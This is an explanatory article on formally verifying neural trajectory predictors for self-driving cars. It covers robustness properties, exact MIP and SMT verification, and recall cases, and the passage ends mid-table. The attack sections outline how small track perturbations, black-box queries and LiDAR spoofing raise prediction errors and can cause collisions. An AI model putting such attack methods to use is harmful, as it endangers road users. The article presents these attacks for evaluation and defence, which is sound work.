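# Formal verification of neural motion predictors for driving: what can be proved, why large networks defeat exact methods, and what can be used instead

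## What a motion predictor does and what it means to verify one

A motion predictor is the part of a self-driving car's software that forecasts where other road users will go over the next few seconds. It takes in the recent tracks of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, often with a map, and outputs their likely future paths. Most predictors today are neural networks, functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training on recorded traffic. Formally verifying a predictor means proving mathematically that its output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

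Bad predictions have already led to recalls. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the robotaxi company Cruise acknowledged that its software could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles and so raise the risk of a collision. Waymo, another robotaxi operator, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* that its system may have mispredicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the one pulling it. Both companies updated their software. Articulated vehicles and tow trucks are common, however, and it is difficult to know in advance which ordinary arrangement a predictor will get wrong.

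### From tracks to a plan

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) uses recordings from a real T-junction called Heckstrasse and marks three places a car might be heading for. A car from the west can reach one of these by going straight on. A car from the north has to enter the junction and cross several lanes of traffic to reach the same exit. A self-driving car waiting there needs to predict whether an approaching car will turn across or go past.

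The predictor takes its input from the sensors and the map. In the Waymo models described in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the input is the position, heading, velocity and dimensions of each nearby road user at each moment of the past five seconds, the shape of the road as a collection of line segments, and the recent state of the traffic lights. From this the model generates possible futures up to 11 seconds ahead. A single forecast would be of little use, because an approaching car might go past or turn across the self-driving car's path. The output is therefore a handful of paths with a probability for each, such as 0.7 for going past, 0.25 for turning across and 0.05 for stopping. Baniodeh and colleagues sample 64 futures and group them into 12 representative ones. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public benchmark, a predictor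 instead gets one second of history and returns six paths of eight seconds each (*TrajFlow*, 2025).

A planner then computes the self-driving car's own path, taking account of the route, comfort and what other road users will probably do. If there is a one-in-four chance that another car will turn across its path, the self-driving car should hold back. A wrong forecast therefore directly affects the planned path. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a pedestrian is about to cross the street, but a small disturbance in the recorded track leads the predictor to forecast that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. The car keeps its speed and, at best, has to make an emergency stop.

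For a proof, the predictor is just a function from numbers to numbers. Zhang and colleagues work with pedestrians and leave out the map, which makes the inputs and outputs easy to count. Each track has 8 past positions with two coordinates each, so a pedestrian with four neighbours gives 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 input numbers. A predicted path of 12 future positions gives 24 output numbers.

### How developers measure error

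The two standard measures compare a predicted path with the path the road user actually took. Let dₜ be the distance between them at time step t, and let there be T steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T  and  FDE = d_T.

If a forecast for the car at the junction is off by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres at four successive steps, its ADE is 1.25 metres and its FDE is 2 metres.

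Since predictors output several paths, benchmarks usually report minADE and minFDE, which count only the error of the path closest to the true one. A predictor with one good path and five absurd ones can therefore score as well as one with six good paths, although a planner has to account for all six. Baniodeh and colleagues also report a version that weights each path's error by its probability, so bad paths count against the score.

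Either way, developers then average the error over a large set of recorded scenes. An average error of 30 centimetres is compatible with an error of ten metres in a single scene. Brewitt and colleagues object that accuracy figures in prediction research generally are statistical averages, which do not guarantee anything about any single forecast.

### Parameters, neurons and inputs

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a simple function to every entry. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer that uses it computes ReLU(Wx + b) and passes the result to the next layer. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) describe the whole subject in these terms in their survey,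 *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

The size of such a network can mean its number of parameters, its number of neurons, or its input dimension, and people often confuse the three. The parameters are the weights and biases, which are learned in training. The neurons are the places where the network applies a ReLU, and each is either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (it outputs zero). The input dimension is how many numbers the network takes in.

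A predictor with 16 inputs (one pedestrian, eight positions), two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and 24 outputs has 100 hidden neurons and 4,624 parameters. Doubling the width of both hidden layers doubles the neurons to 200 and roughly triples the parameters to 14,224, while the input dimension stays at 16. In other networks, these counts can be much further out of proportion. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the networks on which research groups test their verification programs each year, and a few rows show how large the differences can be.

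| Networks, as listed by Ladner and colleagues | Parameters | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 |
| TLL Verify Bench (two-level lattice networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| ViT (small image classifiers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 (a large image classifier) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The largest lattice network has almost a thousand times as many parameters as the small image classifiers but only two inputs, compared with their three thousand.

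### The statement to be proved

Write f for the network, X for a set of allowed inputs and Y for a set of acceptable outputs. Liu and colleagues state the verification problem in one line:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

A statement of this form is a property of the network. At the junction, X might contain every track that stays within ten centimetres of the approaching car's recorded track at each position, to allow for sensor error. Y might contain every predicted path that stays within two metres of the path the car took.

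An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and a single counterexample disproves the property. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a verifier usually checks whether any x in X breaks the property, and that showing no such x exists proves the property.

A verifier gives one of three answers about a property: "holds", "fails" or "unknown". A sound verifier answers "holds" only when the property does hold. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Liu and colleagues define a complete verifier as one that never answers "unknown" and answers "fails" only when the property does fail. Verification that is both sound and complete is called exact.

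Many useful verifiers are sound and incomplete. They compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from X, but may be larger than necessary. If the whole region fits inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, that part may contain no real outputs, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". In Ladner and colleagues' competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, which gives a fair idea of how the field ranks these outcomes.

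### Why testing does not settle it

A toy predictor shows the gap between testing and proof. It takes two numbers, the approaching car's speed and its distance from the junction, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output is how far, in metres, the predicted path strays from the middle of the lane:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(1 − 25·|x₁ − 0.55| − 25·|x₂ − 0.55|).

Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), this is a network with five neurons and 17 parameters. The property is that the output never exceeds half a metre.

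Suppose we test the predictor with speed and distance each set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. All 121 tests return exactly zero, but at (0.55, 0.55), midway between four of the test points, the output is one metre. Random tests do little better. The inputs that break the property cover 0.08% of the square, so a thousand random tests would miss all of them about 45% of the time. A finer grid would catch this spike, but changing both 25s to 250 would shrink the bad region a hundredfold without changing the number of parameters.

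A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. If the speed is at most 0.5, then |x₁ − 0.55| is at least 0.05, so the first subtraction takes away at least 1.25 and the number inside the ReLU is negative whatever the distance is. This proves that the output is zero for all inputs in that half of the square, without testing any of them.

Testing a network on one input would also tell us about nearby inputs if we knew the maximum rate at which its output can change. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing this maximum exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, which means that no known method is always fast.

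Hidden failures also occur outside toy examples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of networks included in the competition. Its designers planted counterexamples that the standard search methods struggle to find. Every property in the set is false, so a verifier that claims to have proved one very probably has a bug.

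In a driving example that concerns steering rather than prediction, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, then computed how far fog or low sun could push the steering off course. For a network trained only in clear weather, on one of their two roads, the error was 0.69 of the tolerable amount at full fog and 0.37 at full low sun. A check at those two conditions would have passed the network, but at intermediate strengths the error reached 1.01 under fog, just over the limit, and 1.87 under low sun. The network left its lane on every simulated lap in both conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate failures. That explanation is uncertain because the laps were run at full strength, and nobody has yet run them at intermediate strengths.

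### The claim that size rules verification out

Proof is much stronger than testing, but the usual reason given for not verifying motion predictors is that the networks are too big. Brewitt and colleagues, who propose decision trees instead, write that verifying predictors built on deep networks is impossible "due their complexity and large number of parameters". More recently, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes the networks that interpret a vehicle's sensor data as massive, with millions or billions of parameters, and says that verification only scales to networks of modest size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit at a few million neurons, a figure that is not directly comparable to a parameter count.

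Networks with more parameters need more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose roughly one billion weights fill about four gigabytes of a graphics processor's memory before verification begins. More hardware can fix that, but the usual claim is that adding parameters makes the difficulty of verification explode, and there is reason to doubt it. Froese and colleagues analyse how that difficulty grows in terms of neurons, layers and input dimension rather than parameters. Ghalan and colleagues advise developers whose network needs more capacity to widen it and keep the camera image small, because extra width adds parameters without enlarging the set of inputs that the verifier has to cover.

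Testing the claim starts with choosing the property, because X and Y determine how useful a proof would be to people on the road. The next step is to run an exact method on a small predictor, which shows what a finished proof looks like and how much computation it takes. Enlarging the network in one respect at a time then separates the effect of adding parameters from the effect of adding neurons and inputs, and approximate verifiers show how much further verification can go without completeness. These results help estimate the prospects for predictors of realistic size, which ranged from 900,000 to 118 million parameters in Waymo's study. Where the prospects are poor, engineers can shrink the predictor until a verifier can handle it, settle for a statistical guarantee, or prove something about where other road users can physically get to, which requires no trust in the forecast. Verifiers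 also have bugs, so someone has to check the proof.

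## Stating the property to be proved

For the car approaching the junction, an engineer could try to prove that the forecast barely changes when sensor measurements are off by a few centimetres, that no predicted path leaves the road, that a real car could drive every predicted path, or that the predicted paths include what the driver actually does. The last property would matter most to a passenger, but nobody can prove it from the network alone.

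### Robustness to small changes in the track

Local robustness means that the output stays acceptable when one given input changes by up to a stated amount. This is easy to state for an image classifier, because the label either changes or stays the same. A predicted path nearly always moves a little, so the definition needs a tolerance and a reference path to measure from. *TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers two reference paths for pedestrian predictors: the path the pedestrian took, and the path the model predicted from the original input.

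Let X̂ stand for the recorded tracks of a pedestrian and the people nearby, and let B(X̂, r) contain every set of tracks in which no coordinate differs from the recorded one by more than r. Many predictors draw their paths at random, so write g(X) for all the paths the predictor can output given X. D is the average distance between two paths, computed like the ADE, Y* is the path the pedestrian took, and s is the tolerance. The predictor has label robustness at X̂ if

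for every X in B(X̂, r) and every Y in g(X), D(Y, Y*) ≤ s.

It has pure robustness at X̂ if

for every X in B(X̂, r) and every Y in g(X), some Ŷ in g(X̂) has D(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s.

Label robustness requires predictions to be accurate as well as stable, while pure robustness requires only stability, so a purely robust prediction can be wrong. Using TrajPAC, which gives statistical guarantees based on sampling, Zhang and colleagues found such a case with r set to 3 centimetres. For one pedestrian in a university scene, the MemoNet network's predictions stayed within half a metre of those for the undisturbed track, but for some of the disturbed tracks they were more than a metre from the path the pedestrian took.

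Several of the same researchers revised the definitions in *TrajRS* (Zhang and colleagues). The paper keeps the formula for label robustness, renamed "robustness for all possible predictions", but r now limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a track's coordinates. Eight positions have 16 coordinates, and changing each by 3 centimetres gives 0.03 × √16 = 0.12 metres. A TrajRS radius must therefore be at least 12 centimetres to cover everything within a TrajPAC radius of 3 centimetres.

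They also add "robustness for the optimal prediction", which counts only the path closest to the truth:

for every X in B(X̂, r), the smallest D(Y, Y*) over all Y in g(X) is at most s.

It was added because a good predictor at the junction gives one path going past and another turning across. The driver takes only one, so the other ends up many metres from Y*, and the predictor fails robustness for all possible predictions because it allowed for both.

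Raising the tolerance avoids this but weakens the guarantee. For one recorded pedestrian, Zhang and colleagues could not certify two of their four smoothed predictors with a tolerance of 2 metres, but could with 3, 4 or 5. Their predictions cover 4.8 seconds in 12 steps. If a pedestrian walks steadily at 1.4 metres per second for that time, a forecast that they will stand still has an ADE of 3.64 metres, so it would pass with a tolerance of 4 metres.

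Counting only the best path is lenient in another way because, like minADE, it ignores how bad the other paths are. The published TrajPAC results have the same weakness. TrajPAC's definition covers every path, but its experiments scored each disturbed input by the closest of 20 sampled paths.

Pure robustness allows a disturbance to remove a predicted path, which would matter at a junction. Suppose the predictor outputs both "going past" and "turning across" for the recorded track, but only "going past" for a slightly disturbed one. The remaining path has a close match among the original ones, so the predictor is purely robust even though the warning of a turn has disappeared. Also requiring every original path to have a close match after the disturbance would fix this. None of these definitions covers probabilities, so a disturbance could cut the probability of turning across from 0.25 to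 0.01 without violating them.

### What the true future does to a definition

All of these definitions except pure robustness contain Y*, the path the road user took afterwards. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues assume in TrajPAC that the input comes from a dataset. In TrajRS, the certification algorithm takes the true path as an input, and the best-path version also uses it to choose which path to return. A car waiting at the junction does not have Y* until the other car has gone through, when a guarantee is no longer useful. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that any evaluation against the true future has the same problem, because a real system does not have that future in real time.

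A proof of label robustness for ten thousand recorded scenes therefore covers ten thousand small regions, each a few centimetres across in every coordinate. This is much better than ten thousand ordinary tests, but the next scene on the road will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions.

### What attacks do to the error

Even within those small regions, many predictors fail. An attack is a search for a counterexample. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from the recorded track, repeatedly moves it a little in the direction that increases the error fastest, and returns it to the allowed set whenever it leaves. A failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists. TrajPAC found some that projected gradient descent had missed.

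In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) attacked two well-known vehicle predictors with changes of at most 25 centimetres. The errors below are average displacement errors (ADEs).

| Predictor | Recordings | Error on recorded tracks | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | German roundabouts | 0.116 m | 4.989 m |
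| ADAPT | German roundabouts | 0.537 m | 0.655 m |
| Trajectron++ | Left turns in a driving simulator | 0.473 m | 0.663 m |
| ADAPT | Left turns in a driving simulator | 1.169 m | 1.867 m |

On the roundabouts, the attack multiplies Trajectron++'s error by 43 but raises ADAPT's by only 22%. On the simulated left turns, Trajectron++ is slightly more robust than ADAPT. Robustness evidently depends on more than the architecture. The training data may explain part of the difference, since Schumann and colleagues added a large and varied driving dataset when training the predictors for the simulator.

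An attacker can increase prediction errors without access to the network's internals. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used only a yes-or-no answer to whether the prediction error had exceeded a chosen threshold, with 1,000 queries per scene. The average error rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, with changes to the track of 0.12 to 0.45 metres by the paper's measure. These figures partly reflect the attack's settings. Once the error passes the threshold, the attack shrinks the disturbance instead of looking for a larger error, so the worst-case error may be higher.

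The largest errors need cautious interpretation. In *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), attacks raised the error of the Wayformer predictor from 1.4 to about 10 metres, even when the attack was designed against another predictor, ADAPT. The researchers conclude that an attacker could develop an attack on one model and use it to fool another. But a third predictor, AutoBot, had an error between 14.47 and 14.50 metres whichever model the attack targeted, and whether the limit was 25 centimetres or a metre. Because this error hardly depends on the attack, it may come from something all the altered tracks share, such as the smoothing the researchers applied to them.

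Measuring error against the recorded future can also count a correct forecast as wrong. Suppose a driver turned left, and an attack alters the recorded approach so much that the car is now going too fast to turn. A forecast of going straight on is then correct for the altered track, but it counts as an error. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect for Trajectron++ on simulated left turns. An attack that moved positions freely, by up to 90 centimetres, raised the error from 0.115 to 4.045 metres, but the altered tracks had an average acceleration of more than 5 g. When the attack altered the acceleration and steering instead, so that a car could drive the result, the error was 1.030 metres. When it also kept the car's future close to the recorded manoeuvre, the error was 0.250 metres,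 although the disturbances were also much smaller.

Which tracks belong in X therefore depends on where the disturbance comes from. If another driver is trying to mislead the self-driving car, X should contain only drivable tracks, and Y* has to change along with them. Sensor errors, however, can make a measured position jump in ways that no car can. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that causes such errors by placing a few objects at chosen spots, which confuses the laser scanner and, through it, the predictor. In tests on a public dataset, the attack led to collisions in up to 63% of cases. Against such errors, X should also include undrivable tracks, and the 4-metre error counts.

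### Rules on the output and limits on motion

Some properties do not involve the true future at all, so a verifier can check them on inputs that nobody has recorded. One kind is a traffic rule. If R is the set of positions that the rule allows, such as the surface of the road, the property is

for every X in the input set and every Y in g(X), every position in Y lies in R.

The input set can now extend beyond a small region around one recording to include, for example, every car on a given approach at any speed up to 15 metres per second. In 2017, researchers checked a lane-change property of this kind on a small predictor.

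A proof of the road-surface rule would mean that the planner never has to plan around a car that is predicted to drive through a building. Predictors do not satisfy this rule automatically. In one setting that Li and colleagues tested, the share of off-road predictions rose from 1.5% to 24.4% under attack. Giving Trajectron++ a map helped, but the share still rose from 0.3% to 5.9% on the dataset where they could test this.

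Rules can also make a predictor worse. Drivers sometimes run red lights, and if a predictor provably never forecasts this, the planner will be unprepared when it happens. A rule that stops the predictor from excluding a possibility is safer than one based on the assumption that everyone obeys the law.

The other kind of property limits predictions to physically possible motion. Let v be the speed, θ the heading and Δt the time between steps. The acceleration and the curvature of a path are

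a(t) = (v(t+1) − v(t)) / Δt  and  κ(t) = (θ(t+1) − θ(t)) / (v(t)·Δt),

and the property is that for every X in the input set, every predicted path keeps a(t) and κ(t) within stated limits at every step. For their drivable attacks, Schumann and colleagues limited the curvature to 0.2 per metre, which is a turning circle with a radius of 5 metres, and took the limits on acceleration from the extremes in their data.

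This property rules out predictions in which a car jumps sideways, and engineers can often get it without verification. Trajectron++ outputs controls such as acceleration and passes them through a simple vehicle model, so a vehicle could always follow the paths it predicts. Attacks still pushed its predictions 4 or 5 metres off course, so having this property does not make a prediction accurate.

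### Why coverage is a claim about people

The property that would protect the passenger is coverage: whatever the other road user does, at least one predicted path is close to it. In symbols,

for every X that can arise in traffic and every Y* that can follow it, some Y in g(X) has D(Y, Y*) ≤ s.

This property resembles robustness for the optimal prediction, except that Y* ranges over everything people might do instead of being a single recorded path. The network's weights completely determine g(X) but contain no information about which Y* can follow. For example, two drivers can approach the junction on identical tracks, after which one brakes and the other turns across. The network gives the same output for both. An exact verifier with unlimited time could compute g(X) for every X, but a proof would also need the possible Y* for each X.

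A predictor can do poorly in a new country even though any theorem about its weights still holds there. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues trained Wayformer on Argoverse 2, a mostly American dataset, and tested it on German roundabouts. The best of its six predicted paths was off by 3.211 metres on average, compared with 1.359 metres for a version trained on the roundabouts. They also measured the miss rate, the share of cases in which none of the six paths comes close enough to the true one, which is roughly a measure of coverage on data. It was 62% for the version trained on Argoverse 2 and 26% for the one trained on the roundabouts.

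A proof of coverage therefore needs a premise about how people drive, and it applies only where that premise holds. The premise can be a physical limit, such as how hard a car can brake, or a statistical assumption that future drivers will behave like the recorded ones.

### Two collisions

Two recalls give an idea of how these properties would have performed in practice. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that one of its empty robotaxis had collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. When a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could, at speeds above 40 mph, make what Zoox called an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going. According to the company's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software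 update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi predicted that the car would move on, so it slowed and steered right, but the car had stopped. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox updated the software on 270 vehicles.

Robustness for the optimal prediction could easily have missed this. If one of the predicted paths had the car stopping, with a probability of 1%, the best path would have been accurate and the property would have held. The fault lay in the confidence, so the property has to mention probabilities. Let d be the other car's distance from the lane, v its speed and b a firm rate of braking. The car can still stop in time if v²/(2b) < d, and a suitable property would be

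for every X with v²/(2b) < d, the paths in which the car stops short of the lane have a total probability of at least 0.1.

With b at 4 metres per second squared, a car creeping forward at 2 metres per second needs half a metre to stop, and one doing 8 metres per second needs 8 metres. Defining X by stopping distance also avoids assuming a speed for such cars, which is useful because the filing describes cars that creep forward, while the company's statement describes the passenger car as "quickly approaching" the lane. A verifier could check this property from the network alone, without knowing the true future, although the figure of 0.1 is still a judgement about drivers.

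The collisions with the towed vehicle were harder to anticipate. Waymo told NHTSA that in December 2023, in Phoenix, one of its cars hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The second collision suggests that the error was stable, and both collisions could have happened even with a proof of pure robustness.

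Other properties might have ruled out what happened. Simple vehicle models assume that a car moves in the direction it points, and this pickup did not, so a limit on physical motion could have excluded its actual path. A traffic rule might have done the same, because the tow truck was driving straight on in a turning lane. Waymo gave no cause in the filing, so it is unclear which assumption failed. Coverage is the property that was violated, but to test for it someone would first have had to think of a pickup travelling backwards at an angle across two lanes. A bound on how far any object can move, whichever way it points, would not have required anyone to imagine that case.

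### Correct predictions and safe driving

A wrong prediction can also be harmless. Suppose the self-driving car is waiting at the junction and forecasts that the other car will go past at 12 metres per second, but it goes past at 10. After three seconds the forecast is 6 metres out, which does no harm because the self-driving car was going to wait anyway. A sideways error of 2 metres can be far more serious, since urban lanes are usually less than 4 metres wide and the other car would appear to be leaving its lane. The ADE does not depend on the direction of the error, so a robustness property based on it would reject the harmless forecast and might accept the dangerous one.

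Experiments with whole driving systems support this. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reported a large gap between prediction accuracy and driving performance. Da and colleagues, using 9,059 real-world scenarios, found only a weak relationship between a predictor's ADE and how well the car drove. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, combined several predictors with two planners in simulation and found that more accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving. In some cases a network with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the full-sized one or better, which is encouraging for verification because it may allow a smaller network to be used. The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the self-driving car, so the results leave out part of the difficulty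 of real traffic.

Bouzidi and colleagues' planners also show why the property has to suit the system that uses the predictions. One planner uses only the most probable path for each road user, so a proof that the best of six paths is accurate is of little use to it, because the best path may be one it ignores. The proof would help the other planner, which prepares for several paths at once. Both planners receive new predictions continually while driving, and Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency between successive predictions also affects the driving. None of the properties above covers this consistency, since each concerns a single forecast.

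Some failures can happen no matter what is proved about the predictor. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The company attributed this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

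## Verifying a small predictor exactly

A verifier needs only the network's weights and a description of the inputs to check that a predictor never forecasts a swerve into an occupied lane. If the network is small, an exact method can determine whether this property holds. One standard method rewrites the network and the property as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which every constraint is linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Airlines and factories have long used such programs for scheduling, so powerful general-purpose solvers exist.

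### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

Everything in a ReLU network is already linear except the ReLUs. Let a be the number going into a ReLU and z = max(0, a) the number coming out, and suppose a always lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace the ReLU with four inequalities and a switch δ, which is either 0 or 1:

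z ≥ a,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ a − l(1 − δ),  z ≤ uδ.

If δ = 0, the last inequality gives z ≤ 0, so z must be 0, and the first then gives a ≤ 0, which means the neuron is off. If δ = 1, the third inequality becomes z ≤ a, so z must equal a, and the second then gives a ≥ 0, which means the neuron is on. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the values that the ReLU can produce.

If l is zero or more, a neuron is always on and z = a. If u is zero or less, it is always off and z = 0. Only unstable neurons, which can be on for some allowed inputs and off for others, need a switch δ.

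The limits l and u come from interval arithmetic, which starts from the smallest and largest possible inputs and computes the smallest and largest possible value at each neuron, layer by layer.

### A proof by hand

Take another toy predictor with the same inputs and output as the earlier one: speed x₁ and distance x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the path's deviation y in metres. This network has three hidden neurons:

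a₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,  a₂ = x₁ − x₂,  a₃ = x₁ − 2,  and  y = z₁ + z₂ + 10z₃.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.2 metres. Interval arithmetic shows that a₁ and a₂ lie between −1 and 1, and that a₃ lies between −2 and −1. The third neuron is therefore always off and can be ignored, despite its large weight. The other two can each output at most 1, which proves only that y ≤ 2.

The mixed-integer program is to maximise z₁ + z₂, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and, for each of the two remaining neurons,

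z ≥ a,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ a + 1 − δ,  z ≤ δ,  δ = 0 or 1.

A solver starts by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. What remains is an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. Adding the third and fourth inequalities gives 2z ≤ a + 1, and therefore

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (a₁ + 1)/2 + (a₂ + 1)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

The relaxed program allows every output the network can produce, along with some it cannot, so 1.5 is a valid upper limit on y, but it is still above 1.2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the relaxed program reaches 1.5 by treating both neurons as three-quarters on, while the real network outputs 1. The solver therefore has to split the problem into cases.

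- **Neuron 1 off.** Then z₁ = 0. Since 2z₂ ≤ a₂ + 1 ≤ 2, y is at most 1, and the solver can leave neuron 2 undecided.
- **Neuron 1 on.** Then z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. With δ₂ still free to be a fraction, the upper limit on y is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5, which can reach 1.5. This case needs another split.
- **Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off.** Then y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at most 1.
- **Both neurons on.** Then y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

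The property holds for every input. The network outputs 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so 1 is the exact maximum. This procedure is called branch and bound. Two unstable neurons have four on-off combinations, but this proof needed only three final cases because one of them covered both states of neuron 2. In the worst case, every combination needs its own case, so n unstable neurons lead to 2ⁿ cases.

The amount of work also depends on the limit. With a limit of 1.6 metres, the first relaxed program would have proved the property without splitting, while at 0.9 metres the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 would have been a counterexample.

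Loose values of l and u make the proof harder. If we had used −10 and 10 for both neurons instead of −1 and 1, the constraints would still have been correct, but the first upper limit on y would have been 10.5 and the proof would have needed all four cases. Tjeng and colleagues measured a similar effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

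### SMT solvers

Another family of exact verifiers uses satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver takes a logical formula that can contain arithmetic and searches for values that make it true. For verification, the formula describes the network together with a violation of the property, such as y > 1.2. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, it returns "SAT" and those values are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, it returns "UNSAT" and the property holds.

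Every ReLU in such a formula is an either-or statement, and a solver that tries every combination soon becomes too slow. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, write that until recently SMT methods had handled only networks of fewer than ten neurons. Their solver, Reluplex, delays splitting neurons into on and off cases. On the toy predictor, it could begin with values that satisfy the linear constraints, such as a₁ = 0.5 and z₁ = 0.75, detect that 0.75 is not max(0, 0.5), and try to repair the mismatch. It splits a neuron only when repairs keep failing, so many neurons are never split. With this method, Reluplex proved safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

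Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. The difference between the two families has narrowed, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the leading complete verifiers, including the SMT-based ones, as forms of branch and bound. Complete verifiers can still run out of time. The results in *Marabou 2.0* (2024) include long runs of queries that ended as "unknown" after 3,601 seconds.

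One use of Marabou in driving is to verify networks that predict how quickly a driver will react. Such predictions help in shared-control driving, where a human sometimes has to take over from the car. *Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, gives guidance based on their 2021 study, with Pakdamanian, of a neural network predictor for shared control. Its example is a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast.

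Marabou can prove that no input within a given distance of a recorded one changes the predicted class, or that none changes it from fast to slow. The same kind of query can check for the opposite mistake, classing a slow driver as fast, which seems more dangerous. Marabou can also vary one input at a time to show which measurements the prediction is most sensitive to. Repeating the query with larger and smaller distances narrows down the smallest change that changes the class.

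These guarantees cover only small regions around recorded inputs. To widen the coverage, Grese and Pasareanu also group recorded inputs that share a label and verify a region around the centre of each group, which they expect to be larger than a region around a single recording. A car could then check while driving whether its current input lies in a verified region.

Running Marabou does not by itself give a guarantee about a set of inputs. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used it on a network that parks a simulated car. They took three scenes and checked whether the network could give dangerous commands, such as accelerating hard while steering sharply left. Marabou ruled out all six sets of commands they tried. However, each query seems to have fixed the input to a single recorded moment, in which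 case running the network once would have given the same answer. They also tested 1,000 versions of each query with simulated sensor noise, and in one setting 11% of them produced the dangerous command. They leave verifying ranges of inputs to future work.

### The 2017 highway predictor

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues at the research institute fortiss applied a mixed-integer program to a motion predictor in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017). The predictor is designed for overtaking on highways. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. It outputs a probability distribution over the car's sideways speed and forward acceleration. This distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, so it can have one peak for staying in lane and another for moving left. Unlike the predictors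 described so far, this one forecasts the self-driving car's own motion, and the car can use the forecast as a suggestion.

The property to verify is that in every situation with a vehicle on the left, the mean leftward speed in the predictor's output distribution stays below a threshold. Before verifying this, the researchers checked that the training data contained no examples of large leftward speeds in such situations.

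The researchers trained networks of different widths, each with four hidden layers, on the same data. For each network, they ran the solver on a 12-core cloud machine to find the highest leftward speed the network could output when there was a vehicle on the left. The parameter counts below exclude the output layer.

| Neurons per layer | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Highest leftward speed | Time |
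|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1,180 | 0.688 m/s | 5.4 s |
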